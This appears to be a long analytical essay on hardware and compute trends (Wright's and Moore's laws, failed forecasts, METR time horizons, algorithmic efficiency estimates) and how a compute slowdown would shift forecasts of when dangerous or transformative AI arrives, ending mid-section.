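The two laws perform so similarly because production has usually grown exponentially too, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cost falls as e^(−μt), with μ now standing for the rate of decline, and cumulative production X grows as e^(rt), then eliminating t makes cost proportional to X^(−μ/r). This is Wright's law with w = μ/r.

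The transistor figures in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) fit this closely. Cost fell at a rate of 0.498 a year and cumulative production grew at 0.582, so w should be 0.86. The paper's direct estimate is 0.85, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 45 per cent.

Even when Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law actual future production figures, it forecast only slightly better than Moore's law across 51 technologies. Cumulative production changes too smoothly to add much information. For DRAM, the growth rate of annual production varied about twice as much from year to year as the growth rate of cumulative production.

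The laws' predictions differ when production stops growing exponentially. The table shows how far cost would fall if production or spending levelled off, based on the transistor figures.

| | Cheaper after 10 years | Cheaper after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, with any level of production | 150-fold | 22,000-fold |
| Wright's law, with constant yearly spending | 35-fold | 300-fold |
| Wright's law, with constant yearly production | 5-fold | 9-fold |

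If spending stays constant, buyers still get more transistors each year as the price falls, so experience keeps accumulating fairly quickly. Even so, after 20 years transistors would cost about 70 times as much as under Moore's law. If AI computing slows with spending, as some expect, and Wright's law holds for AI chips, their price-performance would also improve more slowly, instead of continuing to improve by 40 per cent a year.

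Higher production may not cause the improvement, since lower prices also attract buyers and could raise production. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others that found costs falling exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Nagy and colleagues say their data contain too few cases of non-exponential production to decide between the laws. A levelling-off in AI chip sales would be a useful test.

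### Predictions that Moore's law would end

Predictions of the end of Moore's law are so common that the industry has long joked about them. Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel who was then at the US defence research agency DARPA, made one of the more precise predictions in 2013. He named 2020 as the earliest date for the end, said he could be persuaded of 2022, and expected it to come at the 7 or 5 nm process node. He thought economic limits would end the law before physical ones.

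Colwell's prediction of an end was wrong about density. TSMC was making 5 nm chips in volume by early 2020 and has since moved on to 3 nm and 2 nm, although SRAM cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm. His prediction was very good for cost, and its timing was about right, because CSET's model shows cost per transistor levelling off between 7 nm and 5 nm.

Gordon Moore said in 2015 that he expected his law to end within the next decade or so. That decade is now over, and both transistor density and the number of transistors per processor are growing more slowly than his law's doubling every two years. He was right about the slowdown, but "or so" makes the date too vague to grade strictly.

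Asterisk reported in 2023 that Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap, expected lithography to reach its limits around 2029. That date is still three years away but already looks early. TSMC doesn't expect to need high-NA machines, which offer the finest printing available, for any node it has announced through 2029, so it will probably reach that year without having used them. The limit may be real, but manufacturers are approaching it more slowly than Gargini expected.

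### Predictions that AI computing would slow

In 2022 CSET argued that computing for AI could not keep growing at its past rate because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models congested the data traffic between processors. It said the slowdown might already have begun.

The slowdown in AI computing growth that CSET described had not begun. By CSET's own figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing as the model that popularised deep learning in 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is still about 5-fold a year. CSET was right only that the faster pace OpenAI measured in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, did not last. The error affected CSET's policy advice, which was that governments should focus on attracting and training researchers rather than simply outspending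 rivals on computing.

The essay in Asterisk said that compute would grow at most 17-fold by 2040, with GPT-5 arriving in about that year, if memory bandwidth held training back. It would be unfair to grade this conditional scenario as the essay's forecast, because the essay also considered a scenario in which better software eased the memory problem and compute might grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030.

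OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The name is weak evidence because OpenAI can call any model GPT-5, but training compute supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 25 times as much in 2025. The largest training runs therefore passed the scenario's level for 2040 about 15 years early.

The essay's higher figures have also been too low so far. Growth of 1,000-fold by 2030 is about 2.7-fold a year, while the increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about 4-fold a year. The scenario's condition did not hold despite a real memory gap, largely because companies bought more chips, each with its own memory.

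### The optimists' record

Forecasters who expected steady doubling have made large mistakes too. Intel thought the design of its Pentium 4, launched in 2000, would eventually reach 10 gigahertz. The last models ran at 3.8, and the fastest desktop processors today reach about 6. Falling voltages had supported the rise in clock speeds, and the forecast failed because engineers expected the rise to continue after voltages stopped falling.

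In late 2021, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that Moore's law was healthier than most people thought. The writer fitted 50 years of density data with a doubling every 2.5 years and saw no slowdown. The 30-million-fold total gain given in the same essay implies a doubling every two years instead. The writer thought past false alarms were a reason to be cautious about new predictions of the law's end.

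Four years later, the same writer published a review of the essay. The densest chips on sale were only about 35 per cent denser than the leading chip of 2020, whereas a doubling every 2.5 years would have made them four times as dense. The 2020 chip was unusually dense for its time and 2 nm products were about to appear, but neither fact comes close to explaining the gap. The industry roadmap had also delayed wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033. The writer admitted underestimating how serious the SRAM problem would become.

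Some of the essay's other predictions were more accurate. Spending on AI rose enormously, as the writer had said it could, and connections between chips improved at least as fast as expected. The writer had been pessimistic about DRAM, but its density doubled about once a decade, slightly faster than expected. Several new kinds of memory had looked promising in 2021, but there was little further news about most of them, and the writer concluded that having ten possible solutions to a problem was less reassuring than it had seemed.

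In the discussion below the 2021 essay, a commenter gave a 65 per cent chance that standard AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 per cent chance of a hundred times. From Nvidia's A100 in 2020 to its B200 in 2024, 16-bit speed per watt rose 2.9-fold. Another gain of that size by 2028 would bring the total to about 8-fold, so the tenfold prediction could still come true but looks slightly optimistic. The essayist defended Moore's law but expected a smaller gain than the commenter did.

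### Right about one factor, wrong about the total

Pessimists most often erred by treating a real obstacle as a limit on total compute growth. CSET and Asterisk were right that chips were scarce and memory was slow. But a training run's compute is the product of spending, price-performance, utilisation and time. When one factor stops improving, the others become more valuable, so companies put more money and engineering into them. A forecaster who predicts that total compute will stop growing has to show that the other factors can't compensate.

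The 2021 essay made the opposite mistake. It correctly predicted that computing for AI would keep growing quickly, but was wrong about how much of that growth would come from smaller transistors. It would therefore have been a good basis for forecasting AI training but a bad one for forecasting chip density.

Predictions that a trend will end deserve more trust when they concern a narrow quantity with a known physical cause. When clock speeds stalled, designers could still add processors to a chip, but this did not make the clock faster. A prediction that all computing growth will end needs much stronger evidence. The few cases behind these conclusions are not a random sample, and people probably remember embarrassing predictions better than sensible ones.

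The record is also weaker evidence against forecasts of a slowdown after 2026. CSET's prediction failed mainly because companies could afford to spend far more than they did in 2022. Current forecasts are about spending itself, and several of the largest companies already spend more cash than they take in. More spending could make up for slow progress in other factors, but price-performance would have to improve much faster than it does now to make up for a lack of money.

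## How slower compute growth changes forecasts of dangerous AI

To predict from a hardware trend when dangerous AI will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute such an AI needs and when a developer will have that much. The second estimate depends on chip prices, spending and physical limits. The first is harder, because nobody has built such an AI yet, and it largely determines how much a slowdown matters. A slowdown that starts in 2029 will probably come too late to delay an AI that needs 10 times as much compute as today's largest training run, but it could delay by decades an AI that needs a million times as much.

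Nobody knows exactly how capable an AI would have to be to cause a global catastrophe or help someone cause one. Most published forecasts are about other milestones, such as AI that can do the work of AI researchers, so they are only indirect evidence about when AI could become dangerous.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To estimate how much computation the training would take, she started with the brain, which on her central estimate does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At that rate, it does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in a person's first billion seconds, or 32 years. This was the low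 end of her range. At the high end, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had together done about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on the computation needed to train a neural network about as large as the brain.

These extremes are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Training compute would cover that range in 24 years if it grew 5-fold a year, but would take 116 years at 1.4-fold a year. The same uncertainty about the compute requirement therefore leads to a wider range of forecast dates when growth is slower.

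For the second step, Cotra combined trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms. She assumed that FLOP per dollar would double about every 2.5 years and level off after improving roughly a million-fold. That improvement would take 20 doublings, or 50 years, so the limit mattered mainly for the higher anchors. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it was about 1 per cent of the output of the largest economy. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, but two years later she moved it to about 2040.

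Developers have since passed the lowest anchor, the compute a human brain uses while growing up. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times that much, and the model has not transformed the world. This is only weak evidence against the method, because Cotra allowed for machines learning less efficiently than people, and the higher anchors remain untested.

Newer forecasts keep the two steps but start from measurements of AI instead of brains. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the model that the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, uses to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. A company has one when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.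 The model first based its estimate on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Since August 2026 it can also use revenue, or how much AI speeds up engineers. Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough.

### Turchin on the earliest plausible date

Cotra's headline result was a median, the date by which she thought transformative AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Two years earlier, Turchin's *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* had argued that the median is the wrong date to plan for. Those responsible for a bridge want to know how soon it might collapse, rather than when the chance of collapse reaches 50 per cent. Safety work finished on the median date would be too late in half of all cases. Turchin proposed planning for the date at which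 the cumulative probability reaches 5 per cent. In a 2017 expert survey, the probability of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year, which put that date about four years away.

Turchin also contrasted two measures of computing growth. The first, FLOP per dollar, was growing only tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every 3 to 5 years. The second, the compute used in the largest AI training runs, was doubling every 3.5 months according to OpenAI, which thought this could continue for at least five years. Over five years, the first measure would rise 2- to 3-fold and the second about 145,000-fold. Turchin thought the second was the right one for AI because researchers had switched to better chips, built larger machines and spent more money.

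He chose the right measure but overestimated its growth. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, or roughly 3,000-fold in five years. That is about a fiftieth of the 145,000-fold growth his rate implies, but at least 1,000 times the 2- to 3-fold gain in compute per dollar.

Turchin's early dates are hard to evaluate. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, acknowledged that some predictions for 2021 and 2022 had clearly failed, and put the earliest date, now defined as the point when the probability reaches 10 per cent, before 2030. But an event with a 5 per cent chance should fail to happen 19 times out of 20, so one failure is only weak evidence against a forecast. The date also depends on the threshold. If the probability rises by 1.25 percentage points a year, moving the threshold from 5 to 10 per cent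 postpones the date by four years. The argument for looking at the early part of the distribution doesn't depend on these dates, though, and it seems sound for a risk of harm that people can't undo.

A slowdown in compute growth delays the median date for dangerous AI much more than the earliest date. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance that 10 times today's compute is enough for dangerous AI and a 50 per cent chance that 1,000 times is enough. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the 10 per cent date is 1.7 years away and the median is five years away. If growth drops to 1.4-fold a year after two years, the median moves to 14 years away, but the 10 per cent date stays the same because it comes before the slowdown. The slowdown would therefore be a good reason to relax only for someone who plans for the median.

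### What METR's time horizons measure

The most widely used measurement of AI in these forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a 50 per cent success rate.

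A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The human times are for someone with little background in the project, such as a new hire. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. The test tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

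METR found that an exponential fits the growth of horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. METR can't usefully fit an S-curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in November 2025 to work out what a compute slowdown would do to this trend. It starts from the assumption that the time horizon Y depends only on effective training compute:

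Y = F(A × C),

where C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F is some unknown function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress. A positive β means each percentage improvement gets harder to find as algorithms get better. The equation is Charles Jones's growth equation again, with experimental compute in place of researchers.

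Let g stand for a growth rate. The first equation then gives

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. The second equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so g_A settles at (λ/β) × g_E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the result is

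g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

As long as γ is constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. Slower compute growth affects progress in two ways, because a company with fewer new chips trains smaller models and runs fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. Increasing only training compute tenfold would therefore make the horizon 2.8 times as long, while increasing both training and experiment compute tenfold would make it 7.7 times as long.

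The argument that γ is constant is that horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which is possible in this model only if γ stayed the same. As with Wright's law, data on two exponential trends can't establish whether one drives the other, so the causal link rests on the assumption that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, which changed the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. However, the model excludes the possibility that AI itself does enough research to speed up progress without more compute.

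### The tests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

If γ is constant, models that differ only in compute should fall on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are a convenient test because each family contains models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would.

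A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within families and benchmarks, across 30 data points and a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. But the trend flattened for the largest models, probably in part because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95 per cent. A curve with diminishing returns explained 97 per cent, though a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

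This is reasonable evidence that more training compute lengthens horizons in a regular way. It doesn't test the model's other claim, that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute, because algorithms hardly vary within a family.

### Why distant thresholds slip more

For its main projection, the paper used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as the press reported it in September 2025. On that path, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. One-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability are delayed by only two years, but by seven if compute has diminishing returns.

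If growth becomes k times slower after s years, a milestone that was due in T years is delayed by (k − 1) × (T − s) years. A milestone due before the slowdown isn't delayed. Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as choosing a later milestone, because a model's 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than its 50 per cent horizon and so reaches any given length later.

The calculation starts from a task horizon of 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, so reaching it takes 3.4 doublings. That takes about 14 months if horizons double every four months, and 27 months if compute growth halves immediately and the model is right. The table extends this to other task lengths. The fourth column uses Nesov's case, in which compute growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year when spending stops rising. The last column assumes that compute rises by the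 same absolute amount each year as it does today, and that the horizon rises in proportion to compute.

| Task length | No slowdown | Growth halves now | Growth halves after two years | Spending stops rising after two years | Linear from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 0.4 years | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| One month (167 hours) | 1.1 years | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 2.3 years | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 60 |
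| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 3.4 years | 6.9 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 600 |

The linear column is the least reliable because the formula for algorithms works well only while compute grows quickly. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would still discover something each year, so the real waits would be shorter than 60 or 600 years. Even so, linear growth is the only path in the table that would keep year-long tasks out of reach for decades, and it would hardly delay week-long ones.

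The table also shows why the choice of threshold matters. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. The difference is 1.6 doublings, which take about six months at four months each but would take two years after a spending freeze.

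### Horizons have grown faster than the model allows

The paper assumes a constant growth rate, with time horizons doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth looks faster in later measurements. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the estimated trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues then cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, partly because newer models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

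Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models would have seemed to improve unusually fast as their horizons rose to 30 minutes. But GPT-5's horizon was already well past 30 minutes in August 2025, so this effect can't explain fast growth since then.

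The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size, 1.2 doublings, would shift a forecast date by about five months on the current trend, or about ten months if compute growth halved.

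Within the model, compute growth can't explain the acceleration. With the paper's estimates of γ and λ/β, 5-fold compute growth a year makes horizons double about every six months. Doubling every four months would take roughly 10-fold growth a year, and nothing suggests compute has grown that fast. One possible explanation is the cheap expansion of reinforcement learning. If Toby Ord is right that this cheap expansion is nearly over, horizon growth should slow again even if compute keeps growing at the same rate.

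Another explanation is that AI now helps to develop AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to measure this. Their report of 5 November estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true factor could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration. It was much less confident in its estimate that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

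If this is right, the central assumption that compute alone drives algorithmic progress is already failing. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the result. METR warns that its baseline years may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano conclude that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, which would fit Whitfill and colleagues' approach better.

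OpenAI has also raised the spending plans behind the projection, but this doesn't necessarily remove the slowdown. In the model, horizon growth depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much there is. If OpenAI reaches a high level of spending earlier and then stays there, the slowdown comes sooner. The higher plans postpone it only if planned spending keeps rising steeply after 2028.

### Measuring horizons beyond 16 hours

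The model will get harder to test. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Few of its tasks are that long, so a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. The paper's one-month milestone is ten times this limit.

On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in which it reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks than before and more open-ended work. The exponential trend continues for some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also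 worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

A horizon on well-defined tasks may therefore be a poor guide to research, which involves deciding what is worth trying. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons with records of real work at AI companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he thinks the gap is growing.

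A 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work is about five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months at the current pace of one doubling every four months. If spending stopped rising, the lag would be more than six years. People who doubt that benchmark results carry over to real jobs therefore have more reason to care about compute growth than people who trust the benchmarks.

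Naam's figures depend on the high success rate he chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives results for longer tasks at lower rates:

| Human time for the research task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, AI agents did better on 4–8 hour tasks than they had on tasks half as long in March. So the length of real task they could manage at those modest success rates had more than doubled in seven months. The tasks that researchers give to AI may have changed in the meantime, and success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for some kinds of programming. These results suggest that reliability lags far behind, not that progress on real research is slow. A compute slowdown would delay reliable systems the longest.

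### What current forecasts assume about compute

The AI Futures Project now expects the critical period to come before any spending slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about AI progress, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

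METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues convert its estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November. Selecting only the model runs that match this figure gives a median of February 2027. Their simpler methods extend recent trends in a straight line or at a constant percentage, and give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. All of these methods assume that the inputs to AI progress, including compute, keep growing roughly as they have. This is fairly safe for one or two years, because companies have already ordered many of the chips and started construction.

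Other parts of the forecast are weaker than its view of compute. Its main evidence is one heavily censored estimate with a wide range, and it takes a large step from faster benchmark progress to replacing every researcher. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines have shortened but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting. Cotra, who now works at METR, has moved far from her biological anchors. Mother Jones quotes her saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she also wants far more and better evidence.

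The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with a good forecasting record. In spring 2026, its experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median combines many people's opinions, so it doesn't reflect a single assumption about compute.

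| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Assumption about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 | Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, then levels off |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 2033 | Growth slows from about 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Recent growth continues |
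| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 | No single assumption |

Computing trends matter most to people who share the Forecasting Research Institute's view that dangerous AI is still far away, because spending could level off and conventional chips could reach their efficiency limit by 2050. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 can ignore these trends, since companies have already bought or ordered the chips that would train it.

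Even then, a deliberate slowdown would make a difference. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A fall in investment takes years to work through construction projects and chip orders, but a company or government can stop a training run the day it decides to. A one-year pause that began now would delay a near-term milestone by up to a year, while a spending freeze in 2029 would not delay it at all.

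## Whether better software can make up for slower hardware

A slowdown in hardware would matter less if programmers could get the same results from less computation. They have often managed this, both in AI and in ordinary computing. But AI's software improved while developers were buying far more chips every year, so it's hard to tell how much of that progress would continue without the additional chips.

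### One-off and repeated gains in ordinary software

*There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) reports how long it took to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on a computer with 18 processor cores. A simple program in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, took about seven hours. The same program in C took nine minutes. Dividing the work among all the cores, and ordering it so that data stayed in fast memory, cut the time to under four seconds. Using instructions that do several multiplications at once cut it to 0.41 seconds. The final program was more than 60,000 times faster than the first, a gain that would take about 32 years if speed doubled every two years.

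A gain like this comes from removing waste, so a programmer can make it only once. The last version ran at about 40 per cent of the computer's peak speed, so further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. AI developers have already tuned this kind of multiplication heavily.

Better mathematical methods can keep making software faster for decades. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes software for planning problems in which some answers must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. On identical hardware, the software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. However, the man who designed the speed test ran a company that sells such software, and Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with faster progress.

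Progress in algorithms has slowed across computer science as a whole. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), researchers discovered 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved 34 per cent of the existing ones, but both figures fell in later decades. One possible reason is that some algorithms were already as efficient as theory allows. Nobody knows what that limit is for training an AI model.

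### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency in AI

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance and see how much less computation each new method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model, as their target. For each later model, they calculated the training computation by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes and half as much computation per pass.

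The measured gain depends on the accuracy target. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, so a slightly lower target would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that software progress looks larger when the target is harder, because an old model can reach an easy target with a little more computation but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one.

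### Why estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8- to 5.3-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures: a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3-fold from the falling prices of open models.

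Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a much wider range of tests. They combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale of ability, S, and assumed that

S = k × log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, each built with a single method. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

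The uncertainty comes mainly from k. The Llama 2 family implies a 4-fold gain a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The full range is 1- to 50-fold. If extra compute improved the Llama models only a little, the formula attributes more of the leading models' progress to software.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the minimum training compute needed for an existing ability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate using models from 2023 to 2025. The median across ability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so no single one should be trusted. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

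Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. That figure excludes the computation used to train the original, so a leading lab can't use distillation in the same way to create an ability that no model has yet. In the discussion below the full MIRI post, a critic added that newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks. Many also compute for longer when they answer, which shifts some of the computation from training to use.

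Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that software improves about 10-fold a year, counting all kinds of training, but calls the evidence shoddy. One problem is that the usual statistical methods treat all labs' software as equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the 2024 estimate by up to a factor of nine.

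| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | not given | Matching a 2012 image model, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Ability of leading models on many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, as one author's guess |
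| MIRI | 16- to 57-fold | 2 to 200 for the next year | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

A forecast of when the leading lab will reach a new ability should use one of the middle rows. The last row is more relevant to how soon others can copy that ability.

### What remains when hardware slows

If hardware supplies 4-fold growth a year and software 3-fold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12-fold a year. If hardware then stops growing, effective compute still grows 3-fold a year, but only if software progress doesn't itself need more and more compute.

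The table gives the time until effective compute reaches 1,000 times today's level. The middle row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped rising but chips kept improving. In the last column, software progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model of time horizons.

| Growth of physical compute | Software still improves 3-fold a year | Software slows with compute |
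|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.4-fold a year | 4.8 years | 11 years |
| None | 6.3 years | never |

Whether software progress depends on compute matters more than whether hardware slows to 1.4-fold growth or stops improving completely. If software keeps its pace, a complete stop makes the wait only a year and a half longer than the slowdown does, but even the slowdown quadruples the wait if software slows too.

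### How far software gains depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gains in language models. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in software efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models and found that these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Other published improvements added less than another factor of 10, so the total at small scale was under 100-fold.

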